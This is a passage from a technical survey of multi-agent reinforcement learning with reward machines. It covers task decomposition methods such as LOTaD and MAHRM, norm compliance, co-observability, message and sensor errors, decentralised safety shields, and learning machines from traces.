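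### Searching for event sets

Somebody still has to choose the local event sets for a given team machine. If each event must go to at least one of $n$ agents, there are $(2^n-1)^{|\Sigma|}$ ways to assign the events. For the buttons machine, with three agents and eight events, that is $7^8=5{,}764{,}801$.

Smith, Neary and Topcu automated the choice in *Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). As Shah and colleagues describe it, the method looks for valid divisions, those that pass the bisimilarity check, and gives each a score with three parts:

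- **Size:** the fewer events the agents read on average, the better.
- **Balance:** the closer the event sets are in size, the better.
- **Utility:** the designer can put a number on how valuable it is for a given agent to read a given event, and a higher average is better.

The designer can also list required events, which must belong to a given agent's set, and forbidden events, which must not. For their own version of the buttons task, Shah and colleagues forbade agent 1 to read the events for agents 2 and 3 stepping on and off the red button, and forbade agents 2 and 3 to read each other's. Applying the same restrictions to the eight-event machine leaves only one agent that can read each of those four events and reduces the number of assignments to $7^4=2{,}401$.

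The search can also forbid an action by leaving its event out of every agent's set. If the event occurs, the local machines move to a rejecting state, which is why Smith and her co-authors call them "accident avoidance" machines.

The score does not measure whether a division gives the right agent a reason to comply. The two repaired divisions of the generator task differ in this respect, but they tie on size and balance because each has one set of three events and one set of two. Agent 2 loses its reward for a breach if it also reads the closing of the pipe ($p$), but keeps that reward if agent 1 reads the starting of the generator ($g$) instead.

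A designer who sees the problem can break the tie by making $p$ a required event for agent 2.

### Letting training choose the division

Several valid divisions can score equally well and still differ greatly in how fast the team can finish. A robot might get the job on the far side of the grid when a teammate is standing next to it. The designer cannot allow for this without knowing the layout, so Shah and colleagues let the agents find out. Their method is called LOTaD, for "Learning Optimal Task Decompositions":

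1. Before training, generate the ten valid divisions with the best scores for size and balance. Shah and colleagues weighted size at 2 and balance at 0.5, and used no utilities.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one of the ten and give each agent its local machine.
3. Let all the agents act together. Each uses a copy of the same neural network, whose inputs are the agent's observation, the division in use, the state of the agent's local machine and the state of the team machine.
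4. After the episode, update the network and the record of how well each agent did with its local machine.

Sharing the network lets agents transfer skills between divisions. A robot that learnt to reach headquarters when that was its whole job can reuse that skill in a division where headquarters is only the first stop.

Picking the division is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. For each local machine, LOTaD computes a value estimate from the rewards $r_0,\dots,r_H$ that an agent has earned with it:

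$$V=\sum_{h=0}^{H}\alpha^{H-h}\,r_h$$

The score of a division is the average of these estimates over its agents. To avoid settling too early, the method adds a bonus for divisions it has rarely tried. In the usual form of this rule, known as upper confidence bounds, it picks the division $d$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V_d+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_d}},$$

where $\bar V_d$ is the average, $T$ is the number of episodes so far, $n_d$ is how many of them used $d$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

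Shah and colleagues justify the formula by saying that it gives recent episodes more weight, which matters because the agents keep improving. A decay rate $\alpha$ below 1 would do this, but they set $\alpha$ to 1 in all their experiments. Taken literally, the formula then adds up all past rewards with equal weight, so a division can get a higher estimate just by having had more episodes.

### The hazardous region

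Because LOTaD trains the agents together, they can learn to deal with teammates who get in the way. Shah and colleagues built an environment called Repairs to test this. Three robots on a 7-by-12 grid must repair a red and a yellow communication station. First, any two of them meet at headquarters, which sends out a signal. The team may then visit the stations in either order. The stations lie in a hazardous region that only one robot can occupy at a time. The robots do not know about the region beforehand, so the designer cannot put it into the team machine.

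Suppose the division gives the yellow station to agent 3 and the red one to agent 2. After the signal, agent 3 enters the region and reaches the yellow station, which completes its local machine. The machine gives no further reward, so agent 3 has no reason to move. While it stays, agent 2 cannot get in, and nobody repairs the red station. The division is valid, and the team would succeed if every agent completed its part, but agent 3 has completed its part in a way that prevents agent 2 from doing the same.

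LOTaD deals with this by giving every agent a small extra reward when the whole team finishes and by feeding the state of the team machine to every agent's network. Agent 3 then has a reason to leave and can tell that the task at the red station is not yet done. When Shah and colleagues removed the information about the overall task, the agents were largely unable to complete Repairs, and in a cooking task with a similar bottleneck they learnt more slowly and less reliably. Removing it made no significant difference in the other environments, where agents do not obstruct each other.

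The importance of this information is slightly surprising, because agent 3 could follow the rule "leave the region once your own part is done" without knowing anything about the red station. The team reward, which Shah and colleagues do not mention removing, would still reinforce that rule. The network was therefore capable of the right behaviour but did not learn it. This may be because information about the team's progress helps the learner connect agent 3's departure with a reward that arrives many steps later.

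To track the team machine, every agent has to receive every event while the team is working, which Shah and colleagues admit may be impractical. With every event shared, the local machines no longer reduce communication, and their remaining benefit is credit assignment.

The region resembles the corridor, but the environment keeps the second robot out. The experiment therefore shows whether an agent learns to make way for a teammate, but not whether the teammate would wait if nothing stopped it from entering.

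### The evidence for LOTaD

Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with two alternatives. One picks a single division with the score of Smith, Neary and Topcu before training, breaking ties arbitrarily. The other, called "monolithic", gives every agent the whole team machine. All three used PPO, with five random seeds each, in five environments:

| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Repairs | Three robots meet at headquarters and repair two stations |
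| Cooperative Buttons | Three agents clear a way to the goal, as in the buttons task |
| Four-Buttons | Two agents press four buttons, yellow before red |
| Cramped-Corridor | Two cooks share a narrow kitchen with one pot |
| Asymmetric-Advantages | Two cooks in separate rooms have access to different supplies |

LOTaD did best in all five, and the monolithic learners consistently did worst. The fixed division did well when the arbitrary choice happened to be good, so its results varied more. LOTaD helped even in the kitchens, where the recipe's steps must be done in order. In one division, one cook only had to plate and deliver the soup, so it could fetch a plate and wait by the pot while the other cook added the onions.

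The training curves make LOTaD look somewhat better than it is. At each point they show its best result among ten candidate divisions, while the fixed alternative has only one division. Even if the ten divisions were equally good, the best of ten noisy results would tend to be higher than a single result.

In a separate test on Four-Buttons with ten seeds, very small and very large sets of candidate divisions both made learning harder. A small set may not contain a good division, and a large one takes longer to explore. LOTaD cannot do better than the best division on its list, and it uses the size and balance scores to choose that list before any agent acts.

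Four-Buttons comes closest to a norm. If the team presses red too early, the team machine enters a rejecting state and the team can no longer earn the reward. This rule constrains the order of actions, as does "close the pipe before starting the generator". Shah and colleagues report the discounted reward but not how often the agents pressed red too early, so a low reward could mean that the team was slow or that it broke the rule.

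### Agents too closely linked to separate

Searching for event sets helps only if some division gives the agents small machines. When the agents depend closely on each other, such a division may not exist. In the corridor, for example, each local machine can end up as large as the team machine.

The 2024 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, by Zheng and Yu, addresses this by dividing the task among small groups instead of single agents. Their method, MAHRM, builds on *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023), in which one reward machine can call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. The called machine handles part of the task in a single-agent hierarchy, and MAHRM assigns each such part to a subset of the team.

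In the buttons task, the top machine of such a hierarchy could have four transitions, for the yellow, green and red buttons and the goal. Agent 1 would handle the yellow button and the goal, and agent 2 would handle the green button. Agents 2 and 3 would handle the red button as a pair, with a small machine that tracks who is standing on it. If the pair learns as a single controller on the ten-by-ten grid, it has $100^2\times5^2=250{,}000$ state-action pairs to learn about for each machine state, compared with 500 for one agent and 125 million for all three together.

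A hierarchy like this suits a norm that binds only a few agents at a time. In a warehouse with ten robots, the rule for a corridor that two of them use could remain a single machine for that pair. The two robots would then have no separate halves of the rule that they could each follow while jointly breaking the whole. The computation required grows steeply with the number of agents the norm binds. According to Varricchione and colleagues, MAHRM also describes its subtasks only in propositional logic, which cannot express complex temporal properties, so a designer would need another way to specify a rule about the order of events.

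### Assigning automata at run time

LOTaD learns to divide one team task. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) trains a team for many tasks at once, including tasks not yet specified when training starts. Each agent receives its own automaton, for example "reach token 6 and then token 8", and the team succeeds when every automaton accepts.

Each agent's network receives the current automata of the whole team. After an agent reaches token 6, its automaton shrinks to "reach token 8", so the network's input always shows what remains to be done and the network needs no memory of earlier steps. An encoder converts each automaton into a vector, and two automata get the same vector exactly when they specify the same task. Because the encoder is trained separately, the network does not have to learn to interpret automata while learning to act.

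The agents in these experiments learnt to help each other. In one game, a door stays open only while somebody stands on a button, and agents learnt to keep it open for a teammate. As in Repairs, they could see each other's unfinished work and earned a reward when the team finished.

After training, the designer can use the learned value functions to estimate how well the team would do under each assignment of automata to agents, and pick the best one. With three agents and three automata, there are six assignments to compare. Unlike LOTaD, the method does not check that the automata together express a joint rule. If each automaton reads only what its own agent does, no set of automata can express that Ana must lock the door before Ben sets the alarm.

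### What a search for speed can do to a norm

If every candidate division is valid, the team keeps the norm whenever all the agents complete their parts, whichever division LOTaD selects. But LOTaD scores a division by averaging the agents' individual results, so it can still select one that rewards an individual agent for breaking the norm.

Suppose both valid divisions of the generator task are on LOTaD's list. In an early episode, agent 1 unlocks the door without closing the pipe, and agent 2 goes through and starts the generator. If agent 2 reads $p$, both agents earn 0, and so the average is 0. If agent 1 reads $g$ instead, agent 1 earns 0 and agent 2 earns 1, ignoring discounting, so the average is 0.5. The team behaves the same way in both cases, but the method gives a higher score to the division in which agent 2 has no reason to wait. In lawful episodes, both divisions score the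 same. Ranking divisions by the team machine's output instead would remove this bias.

Discounting creates another problem, even when every breach costs the agents the whole reward. Imagine that one division lets the team finish in $m$ steps but leads to a breach with probability $\varepsilon$, while a more careful one takes $k$ steps longer and never leads to a breach. The fast division has the higher expected return whenever

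$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\gamma^{m}>\gamma^{m+k},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon<1-\gamma^{k}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, which Shah and colleagues used in Repairs and Cooperative Buttons, saving four steps makes up for a breach in up to 18.5% of episodes. With 0.99, the value in their kitchens, the figure falls to 3.9%. Because of the same trade-off, the optimality theorem for automata-conditioned learning guarantees that maximising the discounted reward maximises the probability of success only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A designer who cares more about the norm than about speed should use a discount factor close to 1 or add a penalty for the breach itself.

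The search also determines which agent bears the burden of a norm. The balance score counts events, so an agent that must guard a door all day and an agent that must press one nearby button can both count as having one duty. An optimiser of speed will tend to make the agent whose delay slows the team least wait every time. If the designer reassigns automata at run time, a duty may also move between agents from one episode to the next, so anyone who later investigates a breach needs a record of which agent held the duty at the time.

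Some norms are about which agent does what, and a search can break them if the events do not identify the agent. In Repairs, the event for the yellow station occurs whichever robot arrives there. Suppose a norm forbids the robot that repairs a station from also inspecting it. With only the events "repaired" and "inspected", the team machine cannot express this norm, and the fastest division may well have the nearest robot do both. Removing "inspected" from the repairer's local event set does not help, because that set controls what a robot reads, not what it does. The designer has to give each robot its own repair and inspection events, and add a transition to a violation state for every case in which the same robot does both.

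## Why a valid decomposition can still fail in execution

When a team machine is decomposable, the team complies if and only if every agent does. But trained agents occasionally make mistakes, and an agent can do something its machine has no transition for. Messages get lost, and sensors report events that never happened.

### When each agent usually complies

Let $V_i$ be the probability that agent $i$'s local machine completes when the whole team acts together, and $V$ the probability that the team machine does. If the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, Neary and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that

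$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i-(N-1)\Big\}\ \le\ V\ \le\ \min_i V_i.$$

For the lower bound, note that the team fails exactly when at least one local machine fails. Agent $i$'s machine fails with probability $1-V_i$, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$1-V\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-V_i)\ =\ N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i.$$

Rearranging this gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because the team cannot succeed unless agent $i$ does, whichever agent $i$ is. If each agent succeeds 95% of the time, the team's chances are:

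| Agents | Lowest possible | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

For given individual success rates, the team succeeds least often when its agents fail in different episodes and most often when they all fail in the same ones. Shared events make failures more likely to coincide, which raises the team's success rate. In the buttons task, agent 1's machine can complete only after $red$, the event that completes the other two machines, so the team succeeds whenever agent 1 does and has the same probability of success. A norm that any agent can break alone lacks this protection, because each agent adds more chances for a breach. To guarantee 95% compliance for ten agents without knowing how their failures are related, the designer needs 99.5% compliance from each.

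These probabilities are undiscounted and refer to the team acting together, whereas DQPRM trains each agent on discounted rewards with simulated teammates. Putting training values into the formula can therefore give wrong answers. Suppose three agents always finish, but only after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, each has a value of about 0.12, and the formula would wrongly give the team a 12% or lower chance of success. The simulated signals cause overestimates instead, because agent 1 can succeed in nearly every training episode even if agent 3 never learns to reach the red button.

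The local probabilities must therefore come from trials of the whole team. Anyone who can see the full event sequence in those trials can run the team machine on it and count the successes directly. The bounds are useful when nobody can see the full sequence, for example because each robot's operator reports only that robot's success rate.

### Refusal in the machine and prevention in the world

When the corridor agents report only their entries to each other, the division passes the check under encoding A because agent 1's machine has no transition for $in_2$ while agent 1 is inside. The missing transition blocks the event in the composition, but it does not stop agent 2 from driving in during execution.

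Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, divides events into controllable ones, which a controller can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. A norm is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence of events into a violation. Formally, let $K$ be the set of event sequences that the norm allows, including unfinished ones. The norm is controllable if, for every $s\in K$ and every uncontrollable event $e$ that can occur after $s$, the sequence $se$ is also in $K$.

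The corridor norm can fail this test even with one controller for both robots. In Neary and colleagues' grid, a robot has a 2% chance of slipping to an adjacent cell each time it moves, so a robot driving past the entrance might slip into the corridor. Once the robot has started to move, no controller can prevent a slip. The designer needs a stricter rule that keeps robots from driving past the entrance while the corridor is occupied.

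With several controllers, power over an event is not enough, because the agent that can prevent a breach must also know that it needs to. This requirement is called co-observability. Whenever a controllable event $e$ is possible after $s\in K$ but would break the norm, some agent $i$ that can prevent $e$ must satisfy

$$s'e\notin K\quad\text{for every } s'\in K \text{ with } P_i(s')=P_i(s).$$

Here $P_i(s)$ is what agent $i$ has read of $s$. The condition means that no lawful history that looks the same as $s$ to agent $i$ permits $e$. A standard result is that local controllers can enforce a norm without blocking anything lawful if and only if the norm is controllable and co-observable.

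The corridor division fails this condition. After $in_1$, the event $in_2$ would be a breach, and only agent 2 can prevent it. But agent 2 does not read $out_1$, so it cannot distinguish $in_1$ from $in_1,out_1$, after which it may enter. The bisimilarity check misses this problem because it allows agent 1's machine to block $in_2$, even though agent 1 cannot prevent that event. If agent 1 could lock the door behind it, it could enforce the block. Otherwise, agent 2 has to read agent 1's exits as well as its entries.

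Both repaired divisions of the generator task pass the check, but only the one in which agent 2 reads the closing of the pipe satisfies co-observability.

### A lost token and a false one

In the strict token cycle, agent 1 enters at $c_0$, leaves at $c_1$ and hands over the token $t$ at $c_2$. Agent 2 then does the same from $c_3$ to $c_5$. Suppose agent 1 hands over the token but the message is lost. Agent 1's machine moves to $\{c_3,c_4,c_5\}$, where agent 1 waits for the token to come back, while agent 2's machine stays in $\{c_0,c_1,c_2\}$, where agent 2 waits for the token to arrive. The two classes share no state of the team machine. Neither agent can enter again, even though both have followed the norm.

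Synchronisation is supposed to prevent this by making the agents confirm a shared event before their machines move. But if agent 2 confirms and moves on, and its confirmation gets lost, agent 1's machine stays behind. Adding another confirmation does not help, because that one can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. A time limit does not solve it either, because agent 1 cannot tell whether the message was lost or agent 2 is slow. If agent 1 goes back in after waiting 50 steps, it may meet agent 2.

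A false token has worse consequences. Suppose agent 2 receives a message that $t$ has occurred while agent 1 is still inside, and the designer has added an end-of-shift event, $end$, to all six states:

| Event | Team machine | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $c_0$ | $\{c_0\}$ | $\{c_0,c_1,c_2\}$ |
| $in_1$ | $c_1$ | $\{c_1\}$ | $\{c_0,c_1,c_2\}$ |
| false $t$ | $c_1$ | $\{c_1\}$ | $\{c_3\}$ |
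| $in_2$ | no transition, run ends | $\{c_1\}$ | $\{c_4\}$ |
| $out_1$ | ended | $\{c_2\}$ | $\{c_4\}$ |
| $out_2$ | ended | $\{c_2\}$ | $\{c_5\}$ |
| $end$ | output 0 | complete, output 1 | complete, output 1 |

Both agents earn their full reward for a shift in which they were in the corridor together. The machine is still decomposable, but one step in the proof of Theorem 2 fails. In that step, each local machine reads exactly the projection of the team's event sequence, but agent 2's machine has read a $t$ that is not in that sequence.

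Losing the token is safe, because an agent without permission waits. If agents instead announce their entries and exits, a lost message can be unsafe, because agent 2 will assume the corridor is free if it misses the message that agent 1 has entered. A designer who expects lost messages should therefore make entry depend on receiving a signal rather than on the absence of one.

Late messages can also cause breaches. A delayed token usually only prolongs the wait, but if the network delivers a token twice, the second copy may reach agent 2 after agent 1 has gone back in. Numbering the handovers would let agent 2 discard old copies, but a reward machine has finitely many states, so it must eventually reuse the numbers.

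### Wrong labels

A faulty sensor can do the same damage as a false message. If a labelling function wrongly reports the token with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one false token in a 1,000-step episode is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$. The error lasts beyond that step because it changes the machine's state. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that an agent's estimate of the machine state may quickly diverge from reality.

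Its example is a miner that has to collect gold and take it to a depot, but sometimes mistakes another mineral for gold. If the miner trusts one false reading, it goes to the depot and fails. Digging in several places first is more robust because it raises the chance that at least one find is gold.

The corridor equivalent is to check the token twice. Suppose agent 2 thinks there is a 30% chance that agent 1 has handed over the token, and its receiver is right 95% of the time, whether or not the token was sent. After one positive reading, the probability of a real handover is

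$$\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.05}\approx0.89,$$

so going in would be a breach about 11% of the time. A second positive reading reduces this to about 0.6%, but only if the two errors are independent. A receiver that is stuck on "token received" will give the same wrong reading twice.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls perfect labelling unrealistic because robot sensors are seldom perfect. It introduces Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine from uncertain events and uses it under the same uncertainty. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a later account of the method, Prob-IRM performs about as well as hand-written reward machines at various noise levels and better than recurrent neural networks, which encode the agent's history without an automaton.

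These results are encouraging for the labelling function, but they concern a single agent with a single machine. In a team, two machines can each be plausible given their own readings and still contradict each other. Neary and colleagues' experiments do not test this because they assume that confirmations of shared events always arrive.

### Splitting a shield

A reward machine can only give an agent an incentive to comply with a norm, whereas a shield can prevent the agent from breaching it. A central shield takes the team's situation and returns the safe joint actions. It also excludes actions that cause no immediate harm but leave no safe way to continue. A program finds the safe actions by treating the problem as a game between the team and the environment and computing the situations from which the team can always avoid a breach.

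A central shield has to communicate with every agent at every step. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split it into local shields that need no communication while the agents act. They assume that all the agents observe the same safety-relevant facts, such as their positions relative to each other. For each state of the central shield and each such observation, the algorithm works as follows:

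1. Pick one safe joint action and allow each agent its part of it.
2. Take the agents in turn and try to add each of their other actions. A new action creates new joint actions, because the agent can combine it with anything its teammates are already allowed to do.
3. Keep the new action only if all these combinations are safe and the agents can still tell from their next observation which state the shield is in.
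4. Give each agent its own list of allowed actions.

In the earlier corridor example, the two agents are waiting at opposite ends of the empty corridor. The safe joint actions are (wait, wait), (enter, wait) and (wait, enter). If the algorithm starts from (wait, wait), it can add "enter" for agent 1, because agent 2 is only allowed to wait. It then has to reject "enter" for agent 2, because that would allow both to enter. The resulting local shields keep two of the three safe joint actions and give agent 1 the right of way. Starting from (wait, enter) would give agent 2 the right of way.

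A more cautious split would allow each agent only actions that are safe whatever its teammate does, but both agents would then have to wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* works through a case with the same structure, in which agent 1's shield can let agent 1 enter if agent 2 commits to waiting.

The same paper applies the idea to a task in which two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always be able to get back, so its shield has to keep it out of the doorways unless the holders' own shields make them stay on the plates until the runner reaches the goal.

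Melcer and colleagues' algorithm assigns the right of way arbitrarily, whereas the contract method learns which set of commitments earns the team the most reward. The contract method's safety proof requires the team to change commitments only between episodes. The method can recover the best safe policy only if the list of candidate commitments contains a set that allows it.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) instead gives each region its own shield, and an agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it. If either shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty. This would suit a corridor with a doorkeeper. However, *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that agents can get stuck at the borders because the shields do not share information and so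 reject safe moves.

### What local shields cost

Melcer and colleagues measured how many joint actions are lost when a central shield is split into local shields. In a grid where two agents must not collide, each agent has five actions, so there are 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average and the local shields allowed 22.07, a loss of about 5%. In a second environment, where the agents have momentum and must also stay close together, the average fell from 21.67 to 20.81, about 4%.

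These averages understate how much the shields hinder the agents where a norm applies. Most of the time the agents are too far apart to collide, so the shields forbid few actions. The local shields become more restrictive when the agents are close together, as they would be at the entrance to a corridor.

The effect on what the agents achieved was mixed. The table gives average returns, with the number of safety violations in 100 test episodes in brackets:

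| Environment | Central shield | Local shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map, fixed starts | 90.4 (0) | 89.9 (0) | 90.0 (12.3) |
| Pentagon map, random starts | 88.4 (0) | 80.3 (0) | 89.1 (0.9) |
| Momentum, only positions visible, random starts | 70.8 (0) | 80.5 (0) | 33.2 (115.7) |

Neither kind of shield was consistently better in the grids. In the momentum environment, the local shields did better than the central one, which is surprising because they allow fewer actions. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) suggests an explanation for similar results. A central shield may allow an action at one moment and forbid it at the next because of something the agent cannot see, so the environment seems to keep changing. A local shield avoids this because it depends only on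 what the agent observes.

The agents in the 2022 experiments trained and acted with the same shield. The results therefore show that the shield prevented collisions, but not whether the agents had learnt enough to avoid them without it.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) compared shields with penalties on a small grid with two agents. Collisions declined faster during training when they were penalised, but some still occurred. With a shield, there were no collisions at any stage.

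### When agents see different things

Many teams do not meet the assumption that all agents observe the same facts. In the 2024 paper, Melcer and colleagues drop this assumption and give an example of what can go wrong. Two agents each choose between two actions. In one situation they must choose the same action and in another they must choose different ones, but only agent 1 can tell which situation they are in. If the decomposition fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 has to adapt without knowing the situation, whereas fixing agent 2's action lets agent 1 adapt. As with co-observability, the agent that has the information must be free to act on it.

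The number of ways to make such choices grows exponentially with the number of situations. Melcer and colleagues therefore encode the choices as a logical formula and use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The general problem is undecidable, and their method sometimes fails to find a safe split when one exists.

One test of local shields used agents that can see only adjacent squares and must move at every step. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals a nearby teammate for one step and then has to recharge. On a six-by-six grid with a recharge time of three steps, agents with local shields averaged a return of 65.4, or 74.9 if the shields could also use the previous step, compared with 84.7 for agents with a central shield. With a recharge time of six steps, the averages were −23.8, 30.0 and 76.9. Agents without a shield averaged 83.5 with the six-step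 recharge time, but they sometimes collided.

Yang and Yoshida's local shields make more use of memory. Each shield tracks all the team states consistent with what its agent has observed. This lets even agents that see nothing avoid each other in simple cases by following a fixed schedule of moves. But a shield can run out of safe options, which Yang and Yoshida call shield failure.

In tests, the agents chose at random from the allowed actions. Two agents on a four-by-four grid collided in 72.7% of runs without a shield and in none with one. A very cautious shield often kept the agents in place, and both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. With a more permissive shield, both reached their targets in 92.9% of runs when they could see two cells away, but in only 29.5% when they could see nothing. The permissive shield failed in 32.5% of runs when the two agents could see nothing,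 and in 41.4% when there were three agents that could see one cell away.

In a simulation, it is reasonable to count cases where the shield has no safe action separately from collisions. But a physical robot's surroundings keep changing while it is in that situation. The robot can stop if stopping is safe, but if it is already in the corridor with another robot approaching, stopping may be the wrong action.

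### Errors in the shield itself

A shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model and observations. Melcer and colleagues report in the 2022 paper that several versions of their environment models had subtle but serious bugs before they produced accurate ones. The shields are also large. The central shield for two agents on the grid had 71,130 states before redundant ones were removed, and the size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

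Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning a shield when the designer has neither a model nor a safety specification, provided every agent can observe the whole environment. For a norm, the designer already has the specification, so learning the shield would mainly save them from writing the model.

Combining a shield with a reward machine does not remove the errors described earlier if both use the same events. Suppose agent 2's shield blocks the entrance until its local machine reads the token. A false token would then both advance the machine and open the entrance. A shield that checks agent 1's position directly would still block agent 2, but agent 2 would need a sensor that covers the corridor.

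## Learning the machines from observed behaviour

All the methods so far start from a norm written as an automaton or a formula, but sometimes nobody can write the norm down. For example, a warehouse crew may have shared a corridor without trouble for years and have only a log of events and a note of which shifts went well. A learner then has to infer the machine from traces (recorded event sequences) and a verdict on each trace.

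### Fitting a machine to traces

The standard approach is to find the smallest machine consistent with every trace so far, and to search again when a new trace contradicts it. In the simplest version, the machine must end in its completion state on a goal trace, where the task was finished, and in any other state on an incomplete trace, where it was not. If the current state has no transition for an event, the machine stays in that state.

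In the coffee task, the robot has to get coffee ($c$) and then reach the office ($o$). The learner starts with an initial state $u_0$, a completion state $u_A$ and no transitions.

1. By chance, the robot gets coffee and then reaches the office. This gives the goal trace $co$. Its shorter beginnings, the empty sequence and $c$, are incomplete traces.
2. The smallest machine that fits has one transition, $\delta(u_0,o)=u_A$. It is wrong, but no trace contradicts it yet.
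3. Later the robot enters the office without coffee. The machine moves to $u_A$ although the task is unfinished, so $o$ is a counterexample and joins the incomplete traces.
4. No machine with two states fits any more. With a third state, the search finds $\delta(u_0,c)=u_1$ and $\delta(u_1,o)=u_A$.

Preferring small machines assumes that the rule is simple, and the learned machine omits any part of the rule that isn't needed to explain the traces. Finding the smallest finite-state machine consistent with a set of examples is also NP-complete, so all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

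Learning a prohibition also needs a label for failed traces, so that the learner can tell a team that has broken the norm from one that is still working on the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* separates incomplete traces from dead-end traces, which end in a failure that the agent cannot undo, and requires dead-end traces to finish in a rejecting state.

### Learning local machines during training

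Ardon and colleagues use this kind of search for teams. Each agent infers its own machine while it learns to act, in its own copy of the environment and with Neary and colleagues' simulated signal for shared events:

1. Give each agent a machine with two unconnected states.
2. At each step, update the agent's value estimates with QRM and add the observed event to the trace.
3. If the agent reaches its goal, store the trace as a goal trace and all its shorter beginnings as incomplete traces, and infer a new machine.
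4. If the machine reaches its completion state but the agent has not reached its goal, store the trace as incomplete and infer a new machine.
5. If the episode runs out of time, store the trace as incomplete and keep the machine.
6. Whenever the machine changes, reset the value estimates, because they belong to the states of the old machine.

A program called ILASP infers the machine by searching for logical rules that describe the transitions. If it finds no solution with the current number of states, the procedure adds a state and tries again, so the final machine has as few states as possible.

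The method assumes that the task has already been divided among the agents. Each agent has its own event set, labelling function and signal that its part is finished. In the buttons task, for example, agent 2 has finished when it is on the red button and learns that agent 3 is pressing it too. Whoever builds these signals has to know what each agent's part is, but not the steps that lead to it. The paper's introduction claims that the agents are guaranteed to achieve the team's task, but the method contains no check that would support this. The description of the method says only that the composition of the learnt machines "ideally" captures the collective goal.

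Ardon and colleagues tested the method on 7-by-7 grids with five random seeds, using the buttons task and the two-agent rendezvous. They compared learnt machines with hand-written ones and with agents that had no machine, only a signal at the end. In the buttons task, both the learnt and the hand-written machines led to the maximum reward. The agents without machines needed many more training iterations, but their final policy took fewer steps. In the rendezvous, the learnt machines again led to the maximum reward, while the agents without machines never solved the task.

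One learnt machine, agent 2's, differed from the hand-written version. It had no transition for $off_2$ (agent 2 stepping off the red button), so it would still record agent 2 as on the button after the agent had left. Ardon and colleagues explain that this transition does not contribute to the goal, so the search for a minimal machine leaves it out. The omission does no harm here, because the environment never produces $red$ while agent 2 is off the button. For a norm that requires an agent to stay at its post, this transition would matter most, because it registers that the agent has left.

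### What later work has changed

Most of the newest work on teams still takes the machines as given. Shah and colleagues learn how to divide a team machine, but not the machine itself. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues give each agent its own machine beforehand, and the agent learns to predict what the others will do. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, also start from a team automaton. They split it into contracts, each with a small automaton, a time limit and a required probability of success, and test the trained agents against these requirements. If the agents fall short, the algorithm trains them further or reassigns the subtasks. The tests check what the agents have learnt, but the automata still come from the designer's specification.

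Inference has advanced mainly for single machines. Prob-IRM, the method for misread events in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, gives each trace a penalty, which is smaller for doubtful traces. It then picks the machine that minimises the length of its rules plus the penalties of the traces it fails to fit. This trade-off is risky for norms because breaches are rare. If the only recorded breach has a penalty of 2 and a rule that covers it has length 3, Prob-IRM picks a machine that leaves the breach out.

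*FORM* (2025) learns reward machines whose transitions are labelled with formulas of first-order logic, and uses them to train the policies of several agents. One such transition could express "some robot enters the corridor", whereas an ordinary machine needs a separate event for every robot.

Other methods don't need verdicts. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a machine from the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally, without access to its rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also does without event labels, and reduces the data needed by requesting extensions of particular trajectories. Such methods might suit a norm that people follow but have never scored. However, applying them to each agent separately would raise a problem that better inference cannot solve.

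### Compliant records that imply a breach

Take the both-or-neither norm again, which allows only $c$, $abc$ and $bac$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two agents' signatures on a contract and $c$ is the closing of the file. Agent 1's records contain only $c$ and $ac$, and agent 2's only $c$ and $bc$. Suppose each learner recovers its own set exactly. Together, the two machines then accept

$$c,\quad abc,\quad bac,\quad ac,\quad bc,$$

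and the last two are breaches. The smallest machines are laxer still. A single transition on $c$ fits both of agent 1's sequences, so agent 1's machine ignores signing altogether.

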